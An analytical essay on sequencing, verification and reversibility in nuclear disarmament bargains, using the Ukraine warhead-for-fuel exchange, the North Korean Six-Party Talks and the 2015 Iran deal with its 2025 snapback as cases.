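Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Russia kept control of the launch codes, but the warheads were on Ukrainian soil and contained valuable uranium. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium, help with the cost of dismantling missiles, and security assurances. An arrangement with Russia to exchange warheads for reactor fuel collapsed soon after the two presidents discussed it in September 1993.

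On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Its annex set out a first exchange, to be finished within ten months.

| Party | What it had to do in the first ten months |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | Send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling; remove the warheads from all its SS-24 missiles |
| Russia | Supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium |
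| United States | Advance $60 million to Russia |

Ukraine was the recipient in this deal, and Russia and the United States were the providers. Each warhead corresponded to half a ton of uranium in fuel. The ten-month quota was only about a tenth of the warheads, so Ukraine could see whether the fuel arrived before it gave up the rest. The annex set the same deadline for delivering the warheads and the fuel and didn't specify which should go first, but sending the warheads in trainloads kept the amount at risk small.

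The first train, in early March, carried about 60 warheads. If Russia had then supplied no fuel, Ukraine would have lost roughly 3 per cent of the arsenal and could have kept the rest. Russia could likewise have withheld the next fuel shipment if Ukraine had stopped sending warheads.

Russia was also short of the cash it needed to make the fuel and to transport and dismantle the warheads. It had a contract to sell the United States uranium from its own dismantled weapons, diluted for use in power stations, but it would be paid only as it made deliveries over many years. The $60 million American advance gave Russia money sooner, and Washington would deduct it from later payments under the contract.

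With the advance, Russia didn't have to finance its side of the exchange while it waited for income, and Ukraine didn't have to pay cash for the fuel. The United States took on the remaining exposure. It could afford to because the $60 million was about 0.5 per cent of a contract that the two governments expected to be worth about $12 billion. It could also easily recover the money if uranium sales went ahead. A third party can help in this way even if it can't force anyone to comply.

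The exchange worked. Ukraine met its ten-month quota, Russia supplied fuel, and the last warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. But Ukraine also had other reasons to give up the weapons. It could not readily have used them, it badly needed energy, and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm. American involvement also brought more aid and political attention, so we can't tell how much the matched deliveries contributed.

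The same method could not secure everything Ukraine wanted. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. Ukraine could exchange warheads for fuel in stages until both deliveries were complete, but Russia would have to keep its promise not to invade every year afterward. After 1996, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold if Russia broke that promise. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

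### What small steps cost

The most obvious drawback of small steps is delay, which gives elections, wars and changes of government more time to interrupt the deal and postpones the benefits for honest parties. Negotiators can shorten the rounds, but inspectors still need time to check each one. If the provider makes new payments before inspectors have checked the earlier rounds, it is again risking several rounds at once. Delay is easier to justify when neither side would have accepted a faster exchange.

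More steps also create more occasions for dispute. If each of ten rounds has a 3 per cent chance of ending the deal through an honest misunderstanding, the deal has about a 26 per cent chance of ending that way. Schelling's work on threats offers a partial answer. A recipient may not believe a donor's threat to end all aid over a minor misuse of funds, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe and leaves the relationship intact. Similarly, a provider could reduce the next shipment of oil by a tenth if an inspection is late, and restore the full amount once the inspection takes place.

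Rewards and penalties work only if the parties know the normal amount. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not settled the basic allocations, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a reward or a penalty. That made the plan hard to believe. A disarmament schedule that leaves shipment sizes to later talks would have the same problem.

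A recipient can also break the deal in small pieces. If the provider's only response is to cancel everything, the recipient can delay one visit, then close one room, then remove one camera, without ever doing enough to justify cancellation. Small penalties help with this too, but only if the provider imposes them from the beginning, which it may be reluctant to do when the talks seem to be going well.

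Another objection is that governments will take the easy steps first. They may close an ageing reactor and exchange visits of experts, but leave the weapons for a final round that never comes. Schelling valued easy bargains as practice but worried about using them all up, because once only the ultimate issue remains, even offering to discuss it may look over-eager. The calculations above support putting some hard steps in the middle of the schedule, with worthwhile benefits still to follow. The provider would have to accept more exposure in return, and the recipient would have to agree to give up something important before receiving all the benefits.

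Finally, small steps give a recipient time to stall. Paying for completed steps, rather than for each month of talks, removes the direct reward for delay. But the recipient may want time more than money. If it can build weapons at one site while negotiating over another, a long schedule helps it even when every payment is late. The usual solution is to freeze the programme first and then work through the remaining steps, but inspectors can verify a freeze only at the sites they know about.

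## The Six-Party Talks, 2003 to 2009

The Six-Party Talks were an attempt to disarm North Korea through small reciprocal steps. They began in August 2003, after the Agreed Framework collapsed, and brought together China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas. Between July 2007 and April 2009, both sides carried out much of what they had promised for the first two phases. The talks then broke down before the parties agreed on the phase that would have dealt with the weapons.

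Washington wanted more governments in the talks than in 1994. It hoped they would put more pressure on North Korea and make it harder for Pyongyang to break its promises, according to *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki 2018), a doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with American officials. But a larger group also meant that five governments would have to deliver the benefits, and any of them could fall behind.

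### Opening positions

The United States began by asking for restraint before benefits. In January 2003 President Bush said he would consider a "bold initiative" of energy and farm aid if North Korea first verifiably dismantled its programme, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a report for the US Congress (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010). In June 2004 the United States proposed a more gradual sequence, starting with a freeze and moving on to complete dismantlement, with a permanent security guarantee and talks on energy, sanctions and diplomatic relations to follow.

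North Korea wanted major benefits before it dismantled anything, above all a light-water reactor like the two it had been promised in 1994. China thought the parties should agree on general principles and then work out the practical steps. South Korea offered 2 million kilowatts of electricity, and Russia was also willing to supply energy. Japan wanted North Korea to account for Japanese citizens it had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s, and later made its energy aid depend on this. The parties didn't settle when any of this help should come.

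China's approach produced the Joint Statement of 19 September 2005. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. In the text published by the US State Department, the six governments promised "commitment for commitment, action for action" but did not say which action came first. According to a State Department release quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005), the sequence was left to talks planned for November.

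The parties disagreed almost at once over when North Korea would get a light-water reactor. The other parties had promised to discuss one "at an appropriate time". Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, then had to read out a statement drafted by officials in Washington who disliked the concession. The statement put off any discussion of a reactor until North Korea had verifiably eliminated its nuclear weapons and was complying fully with IAEA inspection rules. North Korea replied the next day that Washington "should not even dream" of dismantlement before providing the reactor.

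Each side had accepted the principle of "action for action" but insisted on giving up its own most valuable item second. North Korea wanted the reactor first, which would have let it keep its weapons for the years a reactor takes to build. Under the American order, North Korea would have disarmed before anyone discussed the reactor. The negotiators eventually left both the reactor and the weapons to a third phase, whose steps they never specified.

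### Banco Delta Asia

On the day of North Korea's reply, the US Treasury published a notice designating Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern. It accused the bank of helping North Korea with illegal activities, including counterfeiting American currency. The action froze about $25 million of North Korean money. Aoki writes that the designation followed a long effort by law enforcement agencies and that nobody had coordinated the timing with the diplomats.

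North Korea said it would not negotiate under sanctions. Insook Kim (2009), in *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy*, counts more than 18 months of deadlock. During that time North Korea tested seven ballistic missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device that October. The Bush administration took the nuclear test as a sign that its approach had failed and began letting its diplomats meet the North Koreans without the other parties.

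The $25 million was small compared with the aid on offer. The United States later spent $146 million on 200,000 tons of fuel oil, or about $730 a ton. At that price, $25 million would have bought about 34,000 tons, under 4 per cent of the million tons in the 2007 agreements. But Aoki says the designation amounted to international financial sanctions, so North Korea probably cared about more than the money in the accounts.

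The agreement of 13 February 2007 did not mention the bank. When the talks resumed in March, however, the North Korean delegation refused to take part until it got the money back, and flew home after four days. The two governments reached a compromise that month, but North Korea did not confirm the transfer until 25 June, when it also said it would begin shutting down Yongbyon. This dispute made both sides miss the 60-day deadline.

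The United States, as the provider, therefore went first, with a benefit that wasn't in the agreement. It removed a penalty it had imposed itself, as with the later blockade of Iran, and this penalty had held up talks for more than a year. North Korea had made its own first step depend on a condition outside the text, and in 2008 it would accuse the United States of doing the same.

### The two agreements of 2007

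The February agreement covered the shutdown and set the total amount of energy aid. A second agreement, on 3 October 2007, gave deadlines for disabling the plants and declaring the nuclear programmes. Disabling a plant meant damaging or removing enough equipment that North Korea would need considerable time to restart it.

| Step | Deadline | Counterpart | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down and seal Yongbyon; readmit IAEA inspectors | 14 April 2007 | First 50,000 tons of fuel oil | Shutdown on 14 July 2007 |
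| Begin delivering 50,000 tons of oil | 14 April 2007 | The shutdown | First tanker docked on 14 July 2007 |
| Deliver up to 950,000 more tons of oil, or the equivalent | None | Disablement and declaration | About 695,000 tons by March 2009 |
| Disable the reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel plant at Yongbyon | 31 December 2007 | The further oil; US steps on sanctions | Eight of 11 tasks done by the end of 2007; never completed |
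| Give a "complete and correct" declaration of all nuclear programmes | 31 December 2007 | The further oil; US steps on sanctions | Submitted on 26 June 2008 |
| Remove North Korea from the US terrorism list | None; "in parallel with" North Korea's actions | Disablement and declaration | Took effect on 11 October 2008 |

North Korea's obligations in the second phase had fixed dates, and on 1 January 2008 it was late on two of them. The agreements set no date for the larger oil deliveries or for removing North Korea from the terrorism list, so it could not say that the United States was late in removing it. They also set no date for checking the declaration.

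North Korea made quick progress on disablement at first. According to Aoki, it completed the work at the reprocessing and fuel plants by the end of 2007. The work at the reprocessing plant, where North Korea separated plutonium from used fuel, included cutting two of the four steam lines and removing the machinery that moved fuel into the building. The work at the fuel plant included removing furnaces, tanks and lathes. The State Department paid North Korea for the labour.

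One task, disabling a stock of unused fuel rods, may have remained unfinished. It was on the American list of 11 tasks but not on North Korea's own list. In January 2009 a South Korean team went to Yongbyon to see whether Seoul could buy 14,800 such rods. Insook Kim reports that the number of completed tasks was still eight out of 11.

### Fuel rods and late oil

The biggest remaining job was to take 8,000 used fuel rods out of the reactor. North Korea told American experts that removing more than about 80 a day would expose its workers to too much radiation, and the two sides agreed on a 100-day schedule that would run past the December deadline. Work began in mid-December 2007 and, at the planned pace, would have ended in late March 2008.

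In January North Korea cut the pace to 30 a day, complaining that a Russian oil shipment due in November had not arrived. It kept adjusting the pace for more than a year.

| When | Rods removed per day | What had just happened |
|---|---:|---|
| Planned rate | 80 | The two sides had agreed on a 100-day schedule |
| January 2008 | 30 | Russian oil was late |
| Early July 2008 | 30, up from 15 in June | Washington had begun the process of removing North Korea from the terrorism list |
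| 14 August 2008 | 0 | The date for removal had passed without action |
| Mid-October 2008 | About 30 | Washington had removed North Korea from the list |
| November 2008 | 15 | North Korea complained that aid was late |
| March 2009 | About 2 | Talks had stalled over verification |

These were small penalties of the kind Schelling's argument supports. The rods suited such penalties well because there were thousands of them and North Korea could choose how many to remove each day.

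But such penalties are less fair, and perhaps less effective, when there are several providers, because one that delivers on time can still face slower disablement when another is late. Russia caused the delay in January, but the slowdown also hurt the United States, which could not make the Russian tanker sail sooner. In the worked example, a single provider decides whether to deliver, so the recipient's response falls on whoever caused it.

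The five providers had agreed to split the million tons equally. According to Manyin and Nikitin, China, Russia and the United States each delivered their full 200,000 tons, counting China's equipment and materials as their equivalent in oil. South Korea delivered 145,110 tons, about two thirds of it in goods such as steel for ageing power plants. Japan delivered nothing. The total was 745,110 tons, about three quarters of what the five had offered, while North Korea finished eight of the 11 disablement tasks.

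Japan withheld its share because it was not satisfied with North Korea's response on the abducted Japanese citizens. It did so even though the February agreement had set up separate working groups on energy and on relations between Japan and North Korea, with the principle that progress in one group should not affect progress in another. Washington looked for other donors, and press reports in October 2008 said that Australia and New Zealand were willing to help, but the 200,000 tons had still not been delivered when the talks ended.

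### The declaration

North Korea claimed to have given the United States a declaration in November 2007. Washington rejected it because it left out uranium enrichment, the issue that had brought down the Agreed Framework. American officials also wanted North Korea to explain its help with a reactor in Syria, which Israel had bombed in September 2007. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme and said aluminium it had bought was for a gun system on ships. It gave the Americans a sample of the aluminium, and their laboratory found traces of enriched uranium on it.

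In Singapore in April 2008, Hill and his North Korean counterpart, Kim Kye Gwan, found a way round the problem. North Korea would declare its plutonium programme in full. The United States would separately list its suspicions about enrichment and Syria, and North Korea would acknowledge that Washington had those concerns. The following month North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon.

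North Korea submitted the declaration to China on 26 June 2008. Its contents remain unpublished, and reports of the plutonium total differ. Insook Kim gives 30.8 kilograms, while *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* (Crail, 2008) gives about 37. American estimates went up to 50. If the true figure was 50, the declaration would have left out at least 13 kilograms by either account, enough for more than one bomb.

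Bush responded the same day. He stopped applying the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law restricting trade with hostile countries, to North Korea and notified Congress that he intended to take North Korea off the terrorism list after the required 45 days. On 27 June North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in front of American officials and foreign television crews. The 11 agreed tasks required only the removal of the tower's wooden interior, and the United States paid extra for the demolition.

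### A new condition

By then the American position had changed. On 18 June Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, told a Washington audience that her government had decided to "move up from issues that were to be taken up in phase three", and gave verification as an example. On 12 July the six governments agreed on an outline for verification. Inspectors would visit facilities, review documents and interview technical staff. They could take other measures only if all six governments agreed, which gave North Korea a veto over anything beyond those three methods.

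The United States then proposed a much more demanding written protocol. It would have given inspectors "full access to any site, facility or location" that might have had a nuclear purpose, including sites North Korea had not declared, and allowed them to take samples. Graphite from the core of the Yongbyon reactor, for instance, could show how much plutonium the reactor had produced over its lifetime. North Korea had reason to worry about sampling, because samples the IAEA took in 1992 had contradicted its account of its plutonium production and led to the first nuclear crisis.

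Washington would not take North Korea off the terrorism list without agreement on the protocol. A State Department spokesman said on 7 August that the United States needed "a strong verification regime before taking action", as Arms Control Today's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* (2008) reported. The 45 days ended on 11 August with North Korea still on the list.

North Korea stopped disabling the reactor three days later. On 26 August it stated that no agreement had made verification a condition for its removal from the list, and that verification belonged to the final phase. In September it began moving equipment back into Yongbyon and had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant. Kim Jong Il, the country's leader, had a stroke at about the time the work stopped. If he had ordered the suspension beforehand, his subordinates may have been unable to reverse it until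 he recovered.

Hill went to Pyongyang in early October and came back with a compromise that was partly written and partly oral. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) lists access to all declared facilities, access to undeclared sites "based on mutual consent", and scientific procedures including sampling. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the terrorism list, and two days later North Korea resumed disablement.

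Neither government published the written text. *North Korea Nuclear Verification* (Bruce Klingner, 2008), a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that outsiders therefore could not check the State Department's claim that it had obtained what it wanted. On 13 November North Korea said that the written agreement allowed only visits, documents and interviews, and compared any further demand to a house search. It added that verification would begin only after it received all the promised energy aid.

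Crail notes that North Korea's denial concerned the written agreement and didn't rule out an oral promise on sampling. Hill maintained that North Korea had made one. But an oral promise gave little assurance to the United States, which had already met its side of the deal by removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### The failure in December

The six parties met in Beijing from 8 to 11 December. China proposed phrases such as "international standards" that might have covered sampling without naming it, but North Korea rejected them. Rice later said that the two sides had agreed on about 80 per cent of a protocol and that the rest concerned scientific procedures such as sampling.

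On 12 December the United States said that oil shipments would stop until North Korea accepted a protocol. The threat was weak because the United States had finished delivering its own share that month. Washington claimed that the other parties had agreed to the halt, but Russia's envoy said his country would go ahead with another 50,000 tons, according to The Korea Times. China also continued its aid, while South Korea reconsidered a shipment of steel plates.

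North Korea appears to have lost little oil by refusing to allow sampling. A State Department official told Crail in late November that about 550,000 tons of aid had been provided, including an American shipment then under way, which left 450,000. About 195,000 tons of that still arrived by March 2009. Japan was withholding another 200,000 over the abductions, regardless of verification. That leaves about 55,000 tons from South Korea, between 5 and 6 per cent of the original package, that North Korea plausibly lost over verification. It also risked losing any benefits from the third phase, but nobody had yet specified what those would be.

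Disablement slowed further in March, to 15 rods a week. By then North Korea had removed about four fifths of the 8,000 rods, and at that rate the rest would have taken roughly two more years.

North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009. The UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April, and the next day North Korea announced that it was leaving the talks and no longer considered itself bound by their agreements. It expelled the IAEA inspectors and American experts, said on 25 April that it had begun extracting plutonium from its used fuel, and tested a second nuclear device on 25 May.

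### Three explanations

One explanation for the failure is that the negotiators scheduled verification too late. American experts at Yongbyon could confirm disablement by inspecting the equipment, but a declaration is worth little until someone can check it. The October 2007 agreement put the declaration in the second phase, alongside North Korea's removal from the US terrorism list, and left the checks to a later phase that the parties had not yet negotiated. The United States was therefore due to give up one of its main political inducements before it could check what it had received in return.

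Hill's account supports this explanation. He told Aoki that the United States might have left enrichment until later if North Korea had agreed to discuss it in the third phase. But North Korea insisted there was nothing to discuss, and Hill said "we had no reason to believe later would be better than earlier". His account is not entirely convincing, since in Singapore he had accepted a declaration limited to plutonium, with only an acknowledgement of American concerns about enrichment.

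Putting verification earlier might not have saved the deal either. North Korea refused sampling even after Washington had removed it from the terrorism list, so it could well have refused in 2007, when it had received less. The talks might then have produced no agreement, and Yongbyon might have kept making plutonium during the 21 months it was in fact shut. A better schedule might have divided verification into parts, with a benefit for each. North Korea had already handed over records and agreed to interviews, so only sampling and access to undeclared sites would have required further benefits.

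Another explanation is that the United States, as the provider, was at fault for adding a condition partway through the sequence. This explanation fits the documents better. The October 2007 agreement required a declaration and disablement in the second phase but did not mention a verification protocol, and Rice publicly acknowledged moving verification forward. North Korea had submitted a declaration in the form agreed in Singapore, and Washington did not call it a violation. North Korea stopped disabling the reactor three days after the United States let the date for its removal from the terrorism list pass.

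Aoki traces the change partly to American politics. Vice President Dick Cheney and some members of Congress opposed the concessions, and the disclosure of the Syrian reactor in April 2008 increased the pressure on Rice and Hill to show results. The draft protocol included parts of a 2003 plan by Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, that would have let American inspectors go anywhere at any time. Hill reportedly had doubts about presenting such a strict proposal, but his superiors overruled him.

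*North Korea Off Terror List* (2008) defends the United States by arguing that Bush had stated the condition from the start of the 45-day notice period. But that period began more than eight months after the October agreement. A stronger defence is that the agreement required a "complete and correct" declaration. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the United States stated in a fact sheet on the day the agreement was announced that this included clarification about uranium. The United States could have rejected the June declaration as incomplete, but it accepted it and then asked for a protocol that would let it look for what was missing.

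The added condition explains the breakdown in August much better than the one in December. By December, Washington had dropped its demand for access to undeclared sites without consent and had removed North Korea from the list. If the new condition had been the only obstacle, the talks should have recovered. North Korea also added conditions, first over Banco Delta Asia and then by insisting on receiving all the promised benefits before verification.

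The remaining explanation is that North Korea never meant to reach the stage of giving up its weapons. Its purchases for uranium enrichment and its help to Syria suggest that it wanted to keep its nuclear options open while it negotiated over Yongbyon. In January 2009 it said that diplomatic relations with the United States had to come before denuclearisation, and that it would remain a nuclear state as long as it faced an American nuclear threat. Selig Harrison, an American analyst who visited Pyongyang that month, reported that officials claimed to have turned 31 kilograms of plutonium into weapons. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

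North Korea's conduct in 2007 and 2008 is weak evidence against the view that it wanted to keep its bombs. A state with that aim could still have shut an old reactor in return for oil, just as a patient cheat complies with small early tests. Complying would have become difficult when inspectors asked for samples, because the results would show how much plutonium the state had and could not be withdrawn.

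A recipient willing to disarm in return for large enough benefits might have refused sampling too. Gary Samore, a former White House official, predicted in November 2008 that North Korea would allow it "if the price is right", and South Korea's foreign minister also thought the North was holding out for more. Little of the agreed aid then depended on whether it allowed sampling. North Korea also wanted larger benefits, a light-water reactor and normal relations with the United States, but the five governments had never set a date for either.

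## Steps that can and cannot be undone

When the Six-Party Talks collapsed, each side could take back some of what it had given. North Korea could extract plutonium again, and the United States could have put it back on the terrorism list. But nobody could recover the oil North Korea had burned, and North Korea could not take back what the Americans had learned from the operating records it had handed over.

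### What makes a step easy to undo

The worked example measured reversibility by the share *r* that a party can recover, which leaves out how long recovery takes, the cost of rebuilding, and who decides. A state that needs a year to rebuild a plant is exposed for that year, even if it eventually gets everything back. An American president can cancel a sanctions waiver alone, but needs Congress to bring back a law that Congress has repealed.

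Each half of the table lists common steps, starting with the easiest to undo. The times are rough because they depend on the plant and how thoroughly someone has disabled it.

| Step | What the party can recover | Time and cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint by the recipient** | | | |
| Seal a plant | Everything | Minutes, at almost no cost | Nobody else |
| Freeze production | The ability to produce, but not the output it missed | Days or weeks | Nobody else |
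| Disable equipment | Most of it | Weeks to a year or more, plus repairs | Nobody else, unless it needs foreign parts |
| Ship material abroad | Nothing, unless it makes or buys more | Months or years | The state that holds the material, if it wants the same material back |
| Destroy a plant | Only the knowledge of how to build one | Years, at nearly the full price of a new plant | Nobody else, unless it needs foreign parts |
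| **Benefits from the provider** | | | |
| Waive sanctions | Future pressure, but not what the recipient has earned | A day, though trade takes longer to stop | The president alone |
| Repeal sanctions | The same | Months or years | The legislature |
| Pay cash | Whatever remains in an account the provider can reach | Days, or never | The bank, or the recipient |
| Deliver oil | Nothing once the recipient burns it | Never | |

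A seal is useful because inspectors find out when someone breaks it and the provider can then respond, although the seal itself hardly slows the recipient down. The provider needs to know whether it can reimpose pressure before the recipient restores its programme.

### Why equal steps can be an unequal exchange

Suppose both sides in the worked example carry out their full commitments at the same moment. Each gives up 60 and receives 100, so each is 40 ahead. Now suppose the provider can take back nine tenths of its benefits, but the recipient can't undo any of its restraint. If the provider withdraws, it regains 54 and keeps the full value of the restraint, which puts it 94 ahead. The recipient has given up 60 and keeps benefits worth 10, so it is 50 behind. Only the provider can profit by leaving after the exchange, even though the two steps were worth the same when they were made.

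If the recipient can also undo nine tenths of its step, the provider does worse by withdrawing the benefit, because the recipient responds by undoing its restraint and each side ends up 4 ahead instead of 40. So the recipient's danger comes mainly from the difference in how easily each side can undo its step. The recipient can safely accept a benefit that the provider can cancel in a day if it can restart its own programme almost as quickly.

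The provider could offer more benefits in return for a permanent step, but if it can withdraw them, it also saves more by leaving the deal. Suppose the recipient sees a 20 per cent chance that the provider will leave. The recipient's expected gain falls from 40 to 22, and the provider would have to add benefits worth about 22 to make up the difference. Extra oil would be better compensation than an extra waiver, because the provider can't take the oil back.

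Making every step reversible isn't a solution either. Two states that can both return to their starting positions within a week can't lose much to cheating, but they haven't disarmed much. A provider usually wants restraint that will last, and a recipient wants relief it can plan around, so each asks the other for permanent steps while preferring to keep its own steps reversible.

### The order in the 2015 Iran deal

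The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action is the best test of these ideas. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. An interim deal in 2013 had paid Iran in instalments for limiting its nuclear programme. The new deal aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). Iran said it had never had a weapons programme.

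*Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the order of steps in the Iran nuclear deal. The deal came into effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. Starting that day, the EU was to adopt a regulation ending its main economic sanctions and the US president was to issue sanctions waivers. Both would take effect only on Implementation Day, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done the physical work on its nuclear programme.

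Signing the relief in advance shortened the period in which Iran had acted but received nothing. Iran still went first in practice, because it had to remove machines and uranium before the relief took effect. But it did not have to finish that work and then hope that officials in Washington and Brussels would start drafting the relief.

In the first four weeks, Iran removed more than 4,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the production hall at its main plant, Natanz. On 16 January 2016, 90 days after Adoption Day, the IAEA reported that Iran had done what the deal required, and sanctions relief began. The "before" figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), and the "after" figures from its *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

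| | Autumn 2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older (IR-1) centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | 15,420 | No more than 5,060 |
| Newer (IR-2m) centrifuges at the same plant | 1,008 | 0 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant | 2,710 | No more than 1,044, none enriching uranium |
| Low-enriched uranium, as uranium hexafluoride | 8,305.6 kg | No more than 300 kg |
| Core vessel of the unfinished Arak reactor | In place | Removed and filled with concrete |

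The number of centrifuges at the two plants fell from 19,138 to about 6,100, and the amount of uranium listed in the table fell by at least 96 per cent. The United States put the cut in Iran's stockpile at 98 per cent, perhaps because it also counted uranium in other chemical forms.

Some of Iran's steps were much easier to undo than others. It moved the surplus Natanz centrifuges to another hall in the same plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring, and could bring them back if the deal failed. At a smaller pilot plant, workers removed the rotors from one set of machines and injected epoxy resin into the pipes, which would be harder to repair. The change to the Arak core was close to permanent, because filling the vessel with concrete made it unusable in a reactor, although Iran kept the vessel on its territory (IAEA 2016).

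The uranium was the hardest large item to replace. Iran could dilute the surplus or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. Between 2007 and October 2015, the main Natanz plant produced an average of about 148 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a month. At that rate, replacing the missing 8,000 kilograms would take about four and a half years, although Iran would not need all of it for a bomb.

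The American sanctions relief was fairly easy to undo. The president waived the sanctions that Congress had written into law and promised to seek their repeal only on Transition Day, up to eight years after Adoption Day. The EU, similarly cautious, ended provisions of its sanctions regulation but only suspended the matching parts of the underlying policy decision until Transition Day.

Iran gave up its uranium and the Arak core in exchange for signatures, which is a fair criticism of the deal. But Iran kept its engineers' knowledge and thousands of centrifuges in storage, and the providers could not recover any income Iran earned under the waivers. Both sides also received much of the value gradually, as another year of oil sales or another year without unrestricted enrichment, so if the deal ended after two years, neither would have lost everything it gave.

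### Snapback

UN sanctions were a harder problem for the providers. The Security Council can normally impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. Under these rules, Russia or China could have blocked the return of sanctions on Iran once the Council had lifted them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) solved this with a procedure called snapback. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, the old sanctions returned after the thirtieth day. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and none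 could any longer use its veto to block their return.

Snapback reduced the risk to the countries offering sanctions relief, above all the United States, Britain and France, because they could give up UN sanctions without relying on Russia or China to restore them. The United States had no such assurance when Kim Jong Un asked for relief from UN sanctions at Hanoi.

Timing also mattered. A complaint was supposed to go through a commission of the participants, then their foreign ministers or an advisory board, then the commission again. These stages took 35 days if nobody extended the deadlines, and the Council's 30 days brought the total to 65. Before the deal, Iran would have needed about that long to produce a bomb. With a year's warning, the providers could complete the procedure and have ten months left, although sanctions can take longer than that to hurt an economy.

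Snapback had weaknesses even for the providers. It brought back six resolutions at once, which made it a heavy response to a small breach, and Schelling's doubts about large threats over minor offences apply. Some benefits would also survive, because the resolution that set up snapback protected business contracts consistent with the deal from retroactive penalties. And Iran had declared that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, so a provider that used snapback would probably lose Iran's remaining restraint.

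### What Iran could do in return

In 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions. He needed no consent from Congress, the Security Council or the other participants. Iran began breaching the deal's limits in 2019 and went further over the following years. By 2025 European governments were pressing Iran to address its stocks of highly enriched uranium, which it had agreed in the deal not to produce for 15 years.

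Iran had no equivalent of snapback. It could complain to the same commission, and if it remained dissatisfied, it could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Read literally, the terms also let Iran notify the Security Council that another state had failed to perform, but the only automatic result would have been the return of sanctions on Iran.

Iran's real remedy, then, was to restore the nuclear capabilities it had given up. It could do this without anyone's permission, and it could exceed one limit at a time, which left room for the United States to return to the deal. The stored centrifuges made the threat credible. But while snapback would restore UN sanctions, more enrichment did not bring back oil customers or foreign investors, and Iran had no way to make the United States restore what it had promised.

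Using the remedy also exposed Iran to a second penalty, because Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and could treat Iran's response to the American withdrawal as non-performance. To Iran, this looked like punishment for answering someone else's breach. The Europeans could reply that they had not left, that Iran still had relief from UN sanctions, and that producing highly enriched uranium went far beyond a proportionate response. The deal's text supports both positions up to a point, because it allowed a partial response without saying how large it could be.

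On 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the three European governments triggered snapback. The process took 30 days and had to be finished before the resolution expired on 18 October, ten years after Adoption Day. The three governments had offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and addressed its highly enriched uranium, but they said that Iran "did not engage seriously", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. When the power to reverse a benefit has an expiry date, the provider can be encouraged to use it just before then, even if more time for talks might serve both sides better.

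The Council voted on 19 September. United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four votes for keeping the relief (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. Russia and China then proposed a delay, which also failed, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Under the ordinary procedure, nine votes would have been just enough to impose sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. The reversed procedure kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, as its designers intended.

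Restoring the sanctions did not return the providers to their original position. Iran responded by suspending its latest arrangement with the IAEA, so the providers had their sanctions back but could see less of the programme. Rudaw reported that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called the decision "unfair, unjust and illegal". The sanctions were also harder to lift again than to restore, because lifting them required a new vote. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that when the United States and Iran signed their memorandum in June 2026, relief depended partly on a divided Security Council.

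Repeal of the American sanctions in 2016 was never on offer, because majorities in both houses of Congress had opposed the deal in 2015. Repeal would have made the deal harder to leave, since Trump would have needed a new law to restore most of the sanctions. Iran's ability to restart its programme did not deter him from leaving either, although the worked example suggests that it should have. He thought the deal was bad and expected pressure to produce a better one. A threat to return to the starting position does little to deter a government that thinks it would do well there.

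### Relief that arrives slowly

Inspectors can count centrifuges on a given day, but nobody can certify that day that a country has received the benefits of sanctions relief, because many of those benefits depend on private companies. After January 2016, many large European banks avoided doing business with Iran, and Iranian officials complained that they had carried out their side of the deal and were still waiting for the benefits.

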